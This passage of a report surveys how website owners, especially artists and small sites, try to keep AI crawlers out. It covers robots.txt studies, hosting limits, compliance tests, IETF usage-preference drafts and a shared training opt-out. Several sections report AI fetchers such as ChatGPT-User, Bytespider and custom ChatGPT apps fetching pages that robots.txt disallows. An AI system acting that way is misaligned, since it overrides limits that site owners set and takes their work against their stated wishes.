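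Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024. After the surge, 12% to 14% of the very largest sites refused at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 8% to 10% of the others. Refusals then grew more slowly, and 484 sites, including some of the largest, removed their rules against GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith, which had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Publishers of that size can use a refusal as a starting point for negotiating a deal.

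The broadest recent count uses the HTTP Archive, a project that regularly records how websites are built. In its September 2026 sample, 13% of 668,523 websites had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. Popular sites write such rules more often. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano (2025) found that almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites named GPTBot in their robots.txt files in July 2025.

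However, some sites name a crawler in robots.txt without blocking it. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) covers a scan of 4,261 files on 5 October 2026, of which 703 named GPTBot and 546 disallowed it. The gap was far wider among the startups that Mehri and colleagues studied. GPTBot was named in 98 of 569 cases, but only 11 sites blocked it from any of the six ordinary addresses checked, such as the home page and the pricing page. These companies want to be found, and many evidently name crawlers to let them in. Mehri and colleagues run a business that measures visibility in AI answers, so they have an interest in the subject, but their counts come directly from the files.

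Site owners who refuse AI crawlers tend to object to training more than to search. In Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells scraping services, 8.4% of sites disallowed GPTBot and 7.3% CCBot, but only 2.9% disallowed OAI-SearchBot.

All of these samples lean towards popular or commercial sites. A personal site with forty readers a week is unlikely to be in most of them, and its owner may not be able to edit robots.txt.

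### What artists know, and what their hosts allow

The best evidence about individuals comes from visual artists. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 people who share their art online, most of whom earn money from it. The researchers recruited them through artists' social and professional networks, and over half lived in North America, so the percentages may not hold for artists in general.

More than 79% of these artists expected AI-generated art to affect their job security at least moderately, and 83% had already done something about it. Most of those who had acted used Glaze, a tool that alters an image slightly to make the artist's style harder for a model to learn. Others posted less work, posted it at lower resolution, or left platforms that did not protect them. When the researchers described a mechanism that would keep AI crawlers off artists' sites, over 97% wanted to use one.

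Yet 59% had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers gave these 119 people a short explanation, which almost all of them understood. 75% said they would be likely to adopt it, though 77% doubted that AI companies would comply. One asked why "a polite notice on a website" would stop companies that copyright had not stopped.

Of the 38 artists who had a personal site and already knew of robots.txt, 27 had never used it there. The reason they gave most often was that they did not know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file. Another five could edit it but also posted on platforms where they couldn't edit it.

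To see how common that lack of control is, Liu and colleagues collected the addresses of 1,182 artists' websites from the member directories of two American associations. Most of the sites used one of a few large hosting services. The researchers opened accounts with the leading services and checked what a customer could change:

| Hosting service | What the owner can change in robots.txt | Artists' sites that disallow an AI crawler |
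|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | a switch for AI crawlers and another for search engines | 17% |
| Wix, paid version | the whole file | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio | a switch for search engines only | 0% |
| Weebly | a switch for search engines only | 0% |
| ArtStation | nothing | 0% |
| Wix, free version | nothing | 0% |
| Shopify | nothing | 0% |
| Carbonmade | nothing; the service disallows GPTBot and CCBot for everyone | 100% |

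Almost every site kept its host's default robots.txt. No artist on the paid version of Wix had edited the file, and the researchers found its editing page confusing when they tried it. Squarespace needs only one click to refuse AI crawlers, but only 49 of 293 artists (17%) had made it, far below the 75% who said in the survey that they would probably adopt robots.txt. People often don't do what they say they will, but many of these artists probably did not know that the switch existed or what it was for.

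Squarespace also overstated what the switch does. Its settings page told customers that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but the switch only adds ten names to robots.txt. Mataroa did not want to make its writers that kind of promise.

The last column of the table understates the protection on some hosts, because robots.txt is not their only defence. Weebly's servers rejected requests from ClaudeBot and from Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance. ArtStation and Carbonmade put a test similar to a CAPTCHA in front of all automated visitors. Only ArtStation and Adobe had terms that explicitly ruled out using customers' work to train generative AI or licensing it to others for that purpose.

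### Which crawlers obeyed Liu's test sites

Liu and colleagues then checked whether the artists' distrust was justified. They set up two small websites, one with a wildcard rule against all crawlers and the other with a rule naming each AI crawler. They linked to both sites from their own pages so that crawlers would find them, and logged the visits from September 2024 to March 2025.

Nine AI crawlers visited the site unprompted. Seven obeyed its robots.txt: GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot, Amazonbot, Apple's Applebot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider fetched the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading the file. The researchers could not explain the visit, since nobody on their team had asked ChatGPT about the site.

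This is good news for an owner who mainly wants to keep her writing out of the large companies' own training crawls, because Bytespider was the only major training crawler that the researchers saw disobey robots.txt. The test was limited, though, because most of the 24 crawlers on their list never visited the two test sites. Those crawlers may obey robots.txt, be inactive, or skip sites that are so small and new.

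In November 2024, the researchers tested assistants that fetch pages on request by prompting them to visit pages. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both read robots.txt and obeyed it. The researchers also examined the 5,000 most popular custom versions of ChatGPT that other companies publish in its app store, many of which fetch pages through their own servers. They found 23 crawlers behind these apps. Only one fetched robots.txt and respected it. One had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly, one usually did not request it, and the other 20 never did. ChatGPT users could therefore still read pages from a site that had refused every crawler OpenAI lists.

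### Refusing at the server as well

A server can also reject a crawler outright by checking the name sent with each request and returning an error instead of the page. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the 10,000 most popular sites did this in October 2024. They visited each site as an ordinary Chrome browser, then under two names Anthropic has used, ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai. If the browser received the page and the supposed crawler received an error or a notice, they counted the site as blocking.

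The researchers counted 1,433 such sites, or 14%. The true share was probably higher, because another 1,487 sites rejected their automated browser regardless of which name they gave it. Only 35 of the 1,433 also named these crawlers in robots.txt, so counts of robots.txt files miss most of the sites that refuse crawlers this way.

Cloudflare offered its customers a switch called Block AI Bots but did not publish which crawlers it covered. To find out, the researchers put their own site behind Cloudflare and sent it requests under the names of the AI crawlers they were studying and 590 other names, with the switch off and then on. The switch blocked 17 AI crawlers and let others through, including Applebot and OAI-SearchBot. Among the popular Cloudflare sites whose setting the researchers could determine, 5.7% had turned the switch on.

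The switch was stronger than robots.txt but less precise, and it could not stop training by Google or Meta. Google-Extended, for example, works only as a line in robots.txt, so Liu and colleagues advise owners to use both. From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's revised controls block training crawlers and AI agents by default on pages with advertisements at newly added domains but still admit search crawlers, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports. Most personal pages carry no advertisements, so their owners still have to choose a setting.

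### A larger experiment with a less cheerful result

Another group of researchers ran a 40-day experiment on 36 websites. According to the summary by Mehri and colleagues, the researchers put controlled robots.txt files on their own servers and measured how often bots that identify themselves fetched and obeyed them. They used three versions of the file, some stricter than others.

Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, such as those that denied them pages, than with milder requests. Bots that gather data for search engine optimisation, which helps sites rank higher in search results, complied best. Search engine crawlers were among the worst, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers came in between.

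Crawlers are less likely to obey stricter rules, which is a problem for site owners who want to keep them out. A mild rule has little effect on a crawler's operator, while a rule that closes pages blocks the content the operator wants. An owner who sees a bot respect a small restriction cannot assume that it will respect a complete one.

Liu, by contrast, found that seven of nine crawlers obeyed a complete refusal. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Liu and colleagues judged each crawler separately, and most of the crawlers they studied belonged to large companies that had publicly promised to comply. The 36-site experiment compared whole categories of bots, so a category with one crawler that always obeys and several that often don't gets a middling score. Liu's result for GPTBot is more useful to a site owner deciding whether to add a line for it, while the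 category figures are a better guide to how much unwanted traffic will continue afterwards.

Timing may also have affected the results. Liu and colleagues kept the refusal on each test site fixed. In an experiment that changes robots.txt, a crawler can keep using a stored copy of the old rules, which the standard allows for up to a day. If it fetches a newly forbidden page during that time, the log will appear to show disobedience.

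### False names in the logs

Both experiments identify bots by their user agent, which any program can fake. An undeclared scraper might call itself GPTBot because some sites that turn away unknown visitors let GPTBot in. The 36-site experiment found that impostors could explain some of the violations by bots that otherwise behaved well.

Impostors distort compliance figures most when the rules are strictest. Suppose the real GPTBot reads a robots.txt file that bans all crawling and leaves after that one request, while an impostor fetches 500 pages under the same name. A researcher who trusts the name will find that nearly all of GPTBot's requests broke the rules. If the file had been permissive, the real crawler would have fetched many pages legitimately, and the impostor's share of requests would have been much smaller. This effect could explain some of the fall in compliance under strict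 rules, but probably not all of it, since operators also have more reason to ignore a strict rule.

Liu and colleagues checked for impostors by comparing each visitor's network address with the list published by the company it claimed to come from. Where a company published no list, they looked for other people's reports of the same crawler at similar addresses. This protects companies from blame for someone else's scraper, but it cannot catch a company that disguises its own. If a company sent one crawler that obeyed robots.txt and another that posed as Chrome, the method would record only the first.

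So the good marks for GPTBot and ClaudeBot apply to those programs and not to everything their owners might obtain.

### Fetchers that act for a user

Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt in November 2024, but OpenAI has since changed its position on the program. Its documentation used to list ChatGPT-User among the programs that site owners could control through robots.txt. On 9 December 2025 the company removed it from that list and added that the rules might not apply to visits started by a user, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. The 2024 result therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT-User still obeys robots.txt.

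OpenAI's reading is compatible with the standard, which describes crawlers as automated clients and does not cover programs that load one page because a person asked a question. Nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before opening a page, and Google has long held that the file does not bind programs under a user's control, such as those that fetch feeds for subscribers. When someone pastes an address into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, the fetch is not very different from a visit in a browser.

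The comparison is weaker when the user has never heard of the site. If someone asks how to replace a capacitor, the assistant's software chooses which pages to open, as a crawler would, and the user may read only the answer. OpenAI uses the name ChatGPT-User whether the user supplied the site's address or the software picked it from a list, so a site owner cannot allow the first kind of visit and refuse the second.

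TollBit, a company that tracks AI bots on publishers' sites, measured how often such fetches happened in the first half of 2026, in data published that August. It counts a bypass whenever a bot successfully fetches an address that the site has explicitly disallowed for it, whatever the operator's stated policy. On European sites, ChatGPT-User had the highest bypass rate, 54%, ahead of Bytespider at 48% and PerplexityBot at 42%, according to *ChatGPT-User обошёл robots.txt на 54% проверенных страниц* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

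Press accounts differ on what these percentages measure. Darth Sahara presents the 54% as a share of recorded cases, while Search Engine Journal writes that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed them. The per-site figure is much weaker evidence about any single request, because one visit could be enough for a site to count. Both accounts give about 15% as the overall bypass figure, but one applies it to requests by AI bots and the other to the page fetchers themselves. The safest reading is that a rule against ChatGPT-User fails on a large share of the sites that have one.

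Earlier TollBit figures, in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, put the average rate of ignoring robots.txt at around 30%, and ChatGPT-User's at up to 42%. The two sets of figures don't necessarily show that most bots have improved while ChatGPT-User has become worse, because the reports may cover different bots and sites, and TollBit's numbers vary a good deal by region. The median European site saw bots ignore its rules nearly three times as often as the median North American one.

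TollBit's sample has 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. Cloudflare and DataDome, a company that blocks bots, told Digiday that their data did not show the same gap in scraping between the continents. The mix of publishers among TollBit's customers may explain part of the gap it found. A large newspaper's site also has answers to far more of the questions people ask ChatGPT than a radio hobbyist's site does, so the rate on personal sites could be quite different.

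False names could inflate these figures too, as Darth Sahara points out. But OpenAI's documentation warns site owners to expect such visits from ChatGPT-User, so impostors are not needed to explain its result. In contrast, when Liu and colleagues compiled their list, Perplexity's documentation said that its search crawler, PerplexityBot, respected robots.txt. Either something else was using PerplexityBot's name or the crawler was not behaving as documented.

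Site owners have reacted mainly to the best-known fetcher, ChatGPT-User, which is the one that most sites disallow. Only 9% of the European sites disallow Claude-User and 13% disallow Perplexity-User, while in North America 26% disallow each. Of the three companies, only Anthropic promises that its fetcher obeys robots.txt, so many owners have disallowed ChatGPT-User, which is less likely to comply, but not Claude-User, which probably would.

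A site owner who also disallows OAI-SearchBot in robots.txt may still receive fetches under the name ChatGPT-User. She also loses most of her visibility in ChatGPT's search answers, though OpenAI may still show an occasional navigational link to her site. Blocking the name ChatGPT-User at the server will stop OpenAI's fetcher, but an impostor can use another name.

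## Signals that say what a page may be used for

A usage signal is a machine-readable statement of what others may do with a page, such as index it for search but not train AI models on it. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to honour a shared signal against AI training, which an engineer at Anthropic designed. This signal should spare site owners from listing every training crawler by name. There is still no agreed signal for grounding, and usage signals don't reduce server load, because they only cover what happens after a crawler fetches the page.

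### Why naming crawlers is not enough

In robots.txt, a site owner can allow search but refuse AI training only if a company uses a separate crawler for each. Googlebot gathers pages for both, so the author of the radio-repair post must either block Googlebot and risk her place in Google's search results or let Google collect her text. An `Allow` line doesn't limit how Google uses that text.

Google agrees that robots.txt covers crawling and not the use of content, and explained this in a video released in October 2026, according to Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*. Google works around the problem with a name of its own, Google-Extended, but if every company invents one, site owners have to keep up with all of them.

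Even if a company runs separate crawlers for search and training, it can later train on a page it fetched for search. An owner who wants to refuse only training therefore needs a statement about use that applies no matter which crawler collected the page.

### Three categories of use

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the robots.txt standard, has spent almost two years on statements about what a page may be used for. Its AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group grew partly out of work on the EU's code of practice for AI models, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). One of the group's two main drafts defines a vocabulary of uses, and the other explains how to attach a statement to a page. Neither is a standard yet.

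The newest version of the vocabulary dates from September 2026. In it, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three categories:

| Category | Label | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Training | `train-ai` | using a page to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model | training models that people use only for other tasks, such as ranking or classification |
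| AI Use | `ai-use` | giving a generative AI model a page that the user did not directly provide | anything that counts as AI Training |
| Search | `search` | selecting pages and directing people to them, with a link and only such excerpts as help them judge relevance | summaries |

Training an OpenAI model on the radio post counts as AI Training. Using the post to train a spam filter falls into none of the categories. Showing the post's title, a line of text and a link on a results page counts as Search. An AI-written summary above those results counts as AI Use, even if it links to the post, because a model received the post as input and the user did not supply it.

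The Search category overrides the other two. If an owner allows search but refuses training, a search engine may still train AI models on her pages, as long as it uses the models and their output only to find pages and link to them. Without this exception, many owners who refuse training might drop out of search, a fear participants raised at a working group session in March 2026. The minutes also record that "essentially all search now has AI under the covers" (IETF, 2026).

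An owner can allow or disallow each category. If she does neither, the preference is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a company should then assume. Suppose the radio author writes this:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

She has refused training and allowed search, but her preference on AI Use is unknown. A company could therefore decide, without contradicting anything she wrote, that it may ground answers in her post.

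The format is easy to get wrong when typed by hand. The only valid values are `y` and `n`. Putting the `n` in quotation marks makes that preference unknown. A capital letter in any label makes the whole statement unreadable, so all the preferences in it become unknown. Neither mistake counts as an error under the rules, so the person who made it may never find out.

A page can also carry several statements, perhaps one from the host and one from the writer. For each category, a single "disallowed" outweighs any number of "allowed", and "allowed" outweighs "unknown". If a blog host permits training on all its blogs and one blogger refuses, her refusal applies to her pages. If the host refuses for everyone, a blogger cannot opt her pages back in with her own signal. This favours cautious owners, whereas in robots.txt a tie between `Allow` and `Disallow` goes to `Allow`.

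A private agreement can override the signals. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that two participants asked for clarity on this point. The current draft says that a contract permitting a use probably applies despite a signal against it, unless the contract says otherwise. This mainly matters to publishers who sell licences, since they can refuse everyone by default and make exceptions for customers.

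Keller and Thomson also leave each company free to decide whether to follow a preference. They aim only to make sure that a company that reads a statement knows what the owner meant.

### Attaching a statement to a page

Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, describe two ways to attach these statements. One is a new kind of line in robots.txt, `Content-Usage`. Suppose the radio author refuses training in general but is happy for companies to train on her beginners' guides:

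```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /notes/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
Content-Usage: /guides/ train-ai=y, search=y
```

A crawler that supports the draft first checks the `Disallow` line in this file to see whether it may fetch a page, then looks for the `Content-Usage` line with the longest matching path. It may fetch the radio post but should not pass it on for training. It may also fetch `/guides/soldering`, which the company may train on. The author repeats `search=y` in the last line because that line replaces the general one for her guides.

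The crawler may not fetch anything under `/notes/`, and those pages have no usage preference. An owner who blocks crawlers from her whole site therefore cannot use this form to also say that nobody should train on copies they obtain elsewhere.

The other method is an HTTP header, a line of information that the server sends along with a page:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

A header applies to one response, so it suits a single image or essay, and a copy that keeps its headers also keeps the preference. But when statements conflict, the most restrictive one applies, so the radio author cannot use a header to permit training on a page where robots.txt disallows it. She has to make that exception in robots.txt by adding a rule with a longer path.

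Both methods require some control over the server, which many artists on hosting services lack. Embedding the preference in the file would suit these artists better, and the preference would also stay in every copy. Illyes and Thomson expect embedding to work well but do not define a method, because each file format would need its own and plain text has nowhere to store a preference.

Neither method applies to copies already taken. A crawler applies the robots.txt rules that are current when it fetches a page, so a refusal the author adds in December does not cover a copy the crawler took in November. The refusal takes effect only once the crawler has read the new file and fetched the page again.

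### The dispute over grounding

The whole vocabulary draft carries a warning that it does not reflect the working group's consensus. Cooper reports, however, that the group has made progress on AI training and, after heated discussion, has mostly settled on a provisional definition of search. The category for grounding and related uses is still contentious.

The definition of training also needed work, and participants at a March 2026 meeting discussed how to describe fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to narrower tasks, according to the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026). The September wording counts any change to a generative model's learned parameters as training, so it doesn't need to distinguish between stages. Another proposal would require anyone who distributes a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training data. The group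 has not decided whether to keep it.

Some drafts have covered grounding and others have left it out. In 2025 the group had two positions that "proved to be irreconcilable", according to Open Future (2026), where Keller works. The editors kept a broad category called "ai-inference", later renamed "ai-use". By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms to finish a minimal version. A replacement called "ai-output" had seemed promising at a meeting in Zurich but then drew criticism. Keller and Thomson defined only training and search in the August version, but AI Use returned in September.

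A participant from EDRLab, which develops technology for digital reading, wondered why the group spent so much time on search when grounding was more important. Many owners of independent sites would probably agree, because refusing training does not stop an assistant from using their work to answer a question, which can leave the reader no reason to visit the site.

The September definition also leaves unclear what counts as a page that the user "directly" provides, which it excludes. The exclusion clearly applies if someone pastes the text of the radio post into a chatbot and asks for a summary, but not if someone asks how to replace a capacitor and the software finds the post. The group has yet to decide whether it applies when someone pastes only the post's address.

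Robots.txt could not make this distinction for ChatGPT-User, which uses one name for both kinds of fetch. If the group counts a pasted address as direct, an owner could let people bring her pages to an assistant without letting the assistant choose them. If it doesn't, an owner who refuses AI Use would also refuse a reader who wants help with an article he already has open.

The arguments continued on the IETF working group's mailing list through the autumn (IETF, 2026). On 31 August, a participant named Nate Hake opened a discussion about what "directly provided by the user" should mean. In October he asked why the group was protecting "non-consensual AI 'user' usage". On 3 November another participant, Farzaneh Badiei, started a thread on accessibility. Blind and dyslexic readers may use AI tools to read a page aloud or simplify it, so a blanket refusal of AI Use could affect them as well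 as the companies.

### One group that refuses training

The October opt-out covers only training and so avoids the dispute over grounding. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted it to the IETF on the day of the announcements. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* lets an owner state a preference in an ordinary robots.txt group. The `User-agent` line contains a "policy token", a name that stands for a purpose rather than a crawler. The token for training is `__usage_ai-training`.

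The radio author could express the same wishes as before with this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /notes/

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /guides/
```

The two groups answer different questions. A crawler uses the wildcard group, or a group with its own name, to decide what to fetch. The company then uses the token's group to decide what it may train on, with the usual rule that the longest matching path wins:

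| Page | May a crawler fetch it? | Preference on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| `/2026/old-radio` | yes | against |
| `/guides/soldering` | yes | in favour |
| `/notes/shopping` | no | against |

The middle column applies if the crawler has no group of its own. GPTBot, for example, would still request the radio post, because no rule in this file disallows it. To stop those requests too, the author needs a separate group for GPTBot.

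A crawler with no group of its own normally follows the wildcard group, but the wildcard group never applies to the token, as Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. A file without a group for `__usage_ai-training` therefore states no preference on training. Kelley points out that this was true of every existing robots.txt file when he wrote the draft.

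The exception stops companies from reading old files as statements about AI. In the example, the author closed `/notes/` to crawlers because she did not want search engines to index it. If the wildcard group applied to the token, a file with only that group would count as refusing training on her notes. Worse, a wildcard group with `Allow: /`, which many owners wrote long before generative AI, could count as permission to train on everything. But with the exception, even an owner who has refused all crawlers for years must add the new group to state her wishes on training.

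It is not yet clear how companies should treat pages that the token's group doesn't mention. In robots.txt, a crawler may fetch any page that no rule matches. If a poet writes only `Disallow: /poems/` in the token's group, her essays might count as offered for training, or she might have expressed no preference about them. On 5 November, someone wrote to the working group to ask for clarification of the difference between no preference, a default of "allowed" and a preference in favour. Until the working group settles the matter, an owner who objects to all training can avoid the ambiguity by writing `Disallow: /`, which covers every page.

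Kelley's design has the practical advantage of using only lines that robots.txt software can already read. According to Sasson, Google's software discards lines it does not recognise, so it would ignore a `Content-Usage` line until Google updated the software. Programs that do not recognise Kelley's token will also safely ignore the group, since no crawler has that name.

### What each company promised

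The four companies back the same lines of text but will not all treat them the same way (Southern, 2026, *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*; Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*).

| Company | Start | What a refusal covers | Effect on grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | early 2027 (planned) | everything that Google-Extended covers | also refuses grounding in Gemini Apps |
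| Microsoft | 1 February 2027, as it crawls pages | training | none; there is a separate setting |
| OpenAI | "in the coming months" | training of its foundational generative models | none announced |
| Anthropic | no date for full support | training | none announced |

Google's version has the largest side effect. If a site refuses training through the shared group and its robots.txt does not mention Google-Extended, Google will treat Google-Extended as disallowed. That name covers both training future Gemini models and grounding in Gemini Apps and on Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses. A site that uses the shared opt-out to refuse training will therefore also disappear as a source from some of Gemini's answers.

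A site owner can reverse this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post by Google's John Mueller, who writes that sites that do so can appear in Gemini Apps and receive clicks from them. But allowing Google-Extended also permits training, and Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to allow grounding while refusing training.

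The shared opt-out doesn't affect whether a page appears in Google Search results, and it doesn't keep the page out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI answers within Search. Those have their own opt-out in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. For a personal site, these answers may matter more than Gemini Apps, because they appear where people would otherwise see a link.

Besides the shared signal, Microsoft will let owners set a training preference for a single page, in the page's HTML or in a header, and that preference will override robots.txt. This would help an artist whose host lets her edit the page but not robots.txt. If robots.txt disallows training and a page allows it, Microsoft will follow the page, whereas under the IETF vocabulary's default rule the refusal would apply.

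Microsoft has a separate setting for grounding, which it allows by default. An owner can refuse grounding completely or let Microsoft's own products use the page while excluding it from the grounding service Microsoft sells to other businesses. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, notes that an owner could refuse training and still let Microsoft's assistant Copilot cite her articles. Refusing grounding may reduce her visibility in AI answers but will not change her ordinary Bing rankings.

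The change could leave owners who have already opted out unprotected. Microsoft has accepted NoArchive and NoCache, two older page tags about storing copies, as AI opt-outs, but will stop doing so on 1 March 2027. Pages without a new preference by then will default to allowing grounding until Microsoft crawls them again. Once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard the old tags on the whole site, so an owner who updates only one page at first could remove the protection from all the others.

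Sites that still use the old tags on 15 December 2026 can set a temporary grounding preference, lasting until 30 September 2027, in Microsoft's Bing Webmaster Tools. Sasson advises them to set this preference first, then update every page before introducing the new signals. A publisher with a technical team can manage this, but a hobbyist who added NoArchive in 2023 and has not read about Bing since will probably miss the deadline.

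OpenAI promises to keep its existing crawler controls alongside the shared signal. It has not explained what it will do if a site allows GPTBot but refuses training through the token, or the reverse, so owners should keep the two settings consistent.

Anthropic's position is less clear. The company already recognises the signal in its instructions to site owners, but on 30 October Kelley told the working group only that it had "already started implementing support". He expected support across its services to take time. Sasson therefore does not count Anthropic among the companies that made an announcement, while Rijo and Cooper do. In the meantime, an owner who wants to keep ClaudeBot out should leave the bot's own robots.txt group in place.

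### What the opt-out adds and what it omits

The companies present the opt-out mainly as a way to save work. OpenAI says owners previously had to identify each crawler and maintain separate rules for every provider. Google says publishers, civil society groups and regulators had asked for an easier method. It adds that the signal gives owners early access to the IETF's definition of training while talks on the other categories continue.

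This improves on a list of crawler names. If Microsoft launches a new training crawler next year, an owner who has already written the token's group does not need to know about it. The signal also covers companies that use the same crawler for search and training, which an owner could not block with a `Disallow` line without losing search traffic. But the opt-out mainly makes it easier to refuse companies that were already willing to comply, since GPTBot and ClaudeBot both obeyed robots.txt on Liu and colleagues' test sites.

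Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, agrees that a single refusal would help owners who are tired of updating their lists. She objects partly to how this one came about. Kelley's draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and the IETF receives more than 1,000 a year. The working group had already agreed to pursue its own method of attaching preferences, the `Content-Usage` line, and had not discussed his draft. Yet if millions of owners add the token because four of the largest companies read it, it could become the standard in practice before the group decides anything. She also notes that OpenAI has contributed little to the group, although it presented the announcement as strengthening its participation.

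An independent site owner benefits more from a signal that companies read than from a better one they ignore. But the process of setting the signal also affects her, because companies that settle the easy category by themselves have less reason to compromise on the hard one, grounding, which is the use that most threatens her visits from readers.

Cooper also criticises making training the only category. Google and Microsoft both support the token and account for almost the whole search market. They could have used the working group's definition of search to create a matching signal, letting a site declare "search: yes; AI training: no". She writes that the industry has meanwhile shifted its attention to inference, which is what a model does when it answers.

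Under Google's and Microsoft's policies, refusing training will not affect a site's rankings, which gives the radio author the combination she wants at those two companies. They could therefore argue that a search signal is unnecessary, but this arrangement depends on each company's policy and its own definition of search. The IETF definition covers links and short excerpts but not summaries, so a signal based on it would let an owner accept a list of links and refuse the AI answer above it. Google's control in Search Console does something similar, but only for people who use Google's dashboard, and it is another company-specific setting that owners have to find.

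Each of the four announcements binds only the company that made it. Undeclared scrapers will not look for the token, and it will not reduce the load on a struggling site. But an owner who mainly wants to stay out of the large companies' training data can refuse fully with two lines, with no downside at three of the four companies. At Google, her site also loses its place in Gemini's answers.

### Tags for individual works

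Artists had a usage signal before most writers did. In November 2022 the art platform DeviantArt introduced two tags, `noai` and `noimageai`, which a site can put in a page's HTML or send as a header. After protests from its members, DeviantArt applied them by default to all the art it hosted. ArtStation adopted them for artists who asked.

The tags' main advantage is that they work page by page and need no access to robots.txt. AI developers have given them little support, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic built their opt-outs around robots.txt instead. One useful exception is img2dataset, a program researchers use to download the images listed in a dataset. It skips images that arrive with one of these tags in the header, unless the user turns the check off. It does not check for tags in the HTML of the page around an image, where an artist is most likely to be able to add one.

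Cloudflare's Content Signals are closer to the IETF's vocabulary. The company introduced them in September 2025 as a robots.txt line with three settings: `search`, `ai-input` for grounding, and `ai-train`. They came into wide use almost at once because Cloudflare added the line to the robots.txt files it already managed for more than 3.8 million domains. The added line allowed search, refused training and left grounding unset. The proposal also went to the IETF working group as a draft, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025).

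The signal's presence on these millions of sites reflects Cloudflare's defaults more than owners' choices. It is free for a small site and already covers grounding, the category on which the IETF is stuck. But it has no effect unless an AI company supports it, and software that discards unfamiliar lines will ignore it. Since October 2026, owners of small sites have had good reason to add Kelley's token as well.

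### Signals that ask for something in return

Some owners would accept AI use on conditions. In June 2025, Creative Commons, which publishes licences for sharing work freely, proposed a set of signals for them. With all of these signals, the owner asks AI developers to give credit. With some, the owner also asks for a contribution to whoever maintains the work, a contribution to the wider commons, or an open model.

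This fits the complaint of web authors such as Coyote, who want credit more than money. But Creative Commons relies on shared norms to persuade companies, and no large AI developer had committed to the signals when Creative Commons proposed them. Conditions are also awkward to combine with the IETF format, because a crawler that follows the current vocabulary must ignore any terms attached to a preference and read only the yes or no. It would treat "yes, with credit" as a yes. "No, except with credit" is safer, because a crawler that misses the exception still reads a refusal.

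Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers state terms, including payment, for the use of their pages. A group of web publishers and technologists launched it in September 2025, with Reddit, Yahoo and Medium among its first supporters. A line in robots.txt points to a file with the site's licence, which can permit free use, require credit, or set a price for each crawl or for each answer that draws on a page. Publishers can also join the RSL Collective, which aims to negotiate for its members, as music societies collect royalties for songwriters.

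The collective is the most promising part of RSL for a site with no bargaining power. AI companies will not negotiate with a radio hobbyist, but they might negotiate with an organisation that represents thousands of sites. The plan needs companies willing to pay, and RSL launched without a commitment from any major AI developer. Even Reddit, which has far more to sell, reported no new data deals in the summer of 2026. Until companies agree to pay, an RSL file mainly records that the owner did not offer her work for free.

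Cloudflare's pay per crawl goes further by withholding the page until the crawler agrees to pay. Cloudflare began testing it with a limited group of customers in July 2025. When a participating crawler requests a page, the server can answer with code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. If the crawler accepts, it gets the page, and Cloudflare collects the money and pays the owner. Pay per crawl is therefore a form of access control, and it works only against crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise.

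A small site would earn very little. Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl collected about 51 pages per host on average. At one cent per page, a crawler that collected that many would pay the owner 51 cents. Setting a price could still be worthwhile, because crawlers that refuse to pay stay out, and a large code archive with millions of pages might earn enough to cover some of its server costs. But the volunteers who run such archives would have to send their traffic through Cloudflare, and they couldn't bill the scrapers that cause most of their trouble, because those scrapers hide their identities.

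## Community rules on Mastodon, Bluesky and other shared servers

A Mastodon server's administrator writes one robots.txt file for all its members, even if one is a poet who objects to AI training and another is a programmer who wants assistants to cite him. Some communities also state their wishes in server rules or terms of service, where they can ask for things that robots.txt cannot express, such as permission before anyone studies their members. But fediverse servers send each other copies of their members' posts, so a copy can end up on a server that allows what the author's own server refuses.

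### One post on three servers

Suppose the woman who wrote the radio-repair post also has an account on workshop.example, a Mastodon server for hobbyists, where she writes a public post about replacing a capacitor. The server's rules forbid scraping, and its administrator disallows training crawlers in robots.txt.

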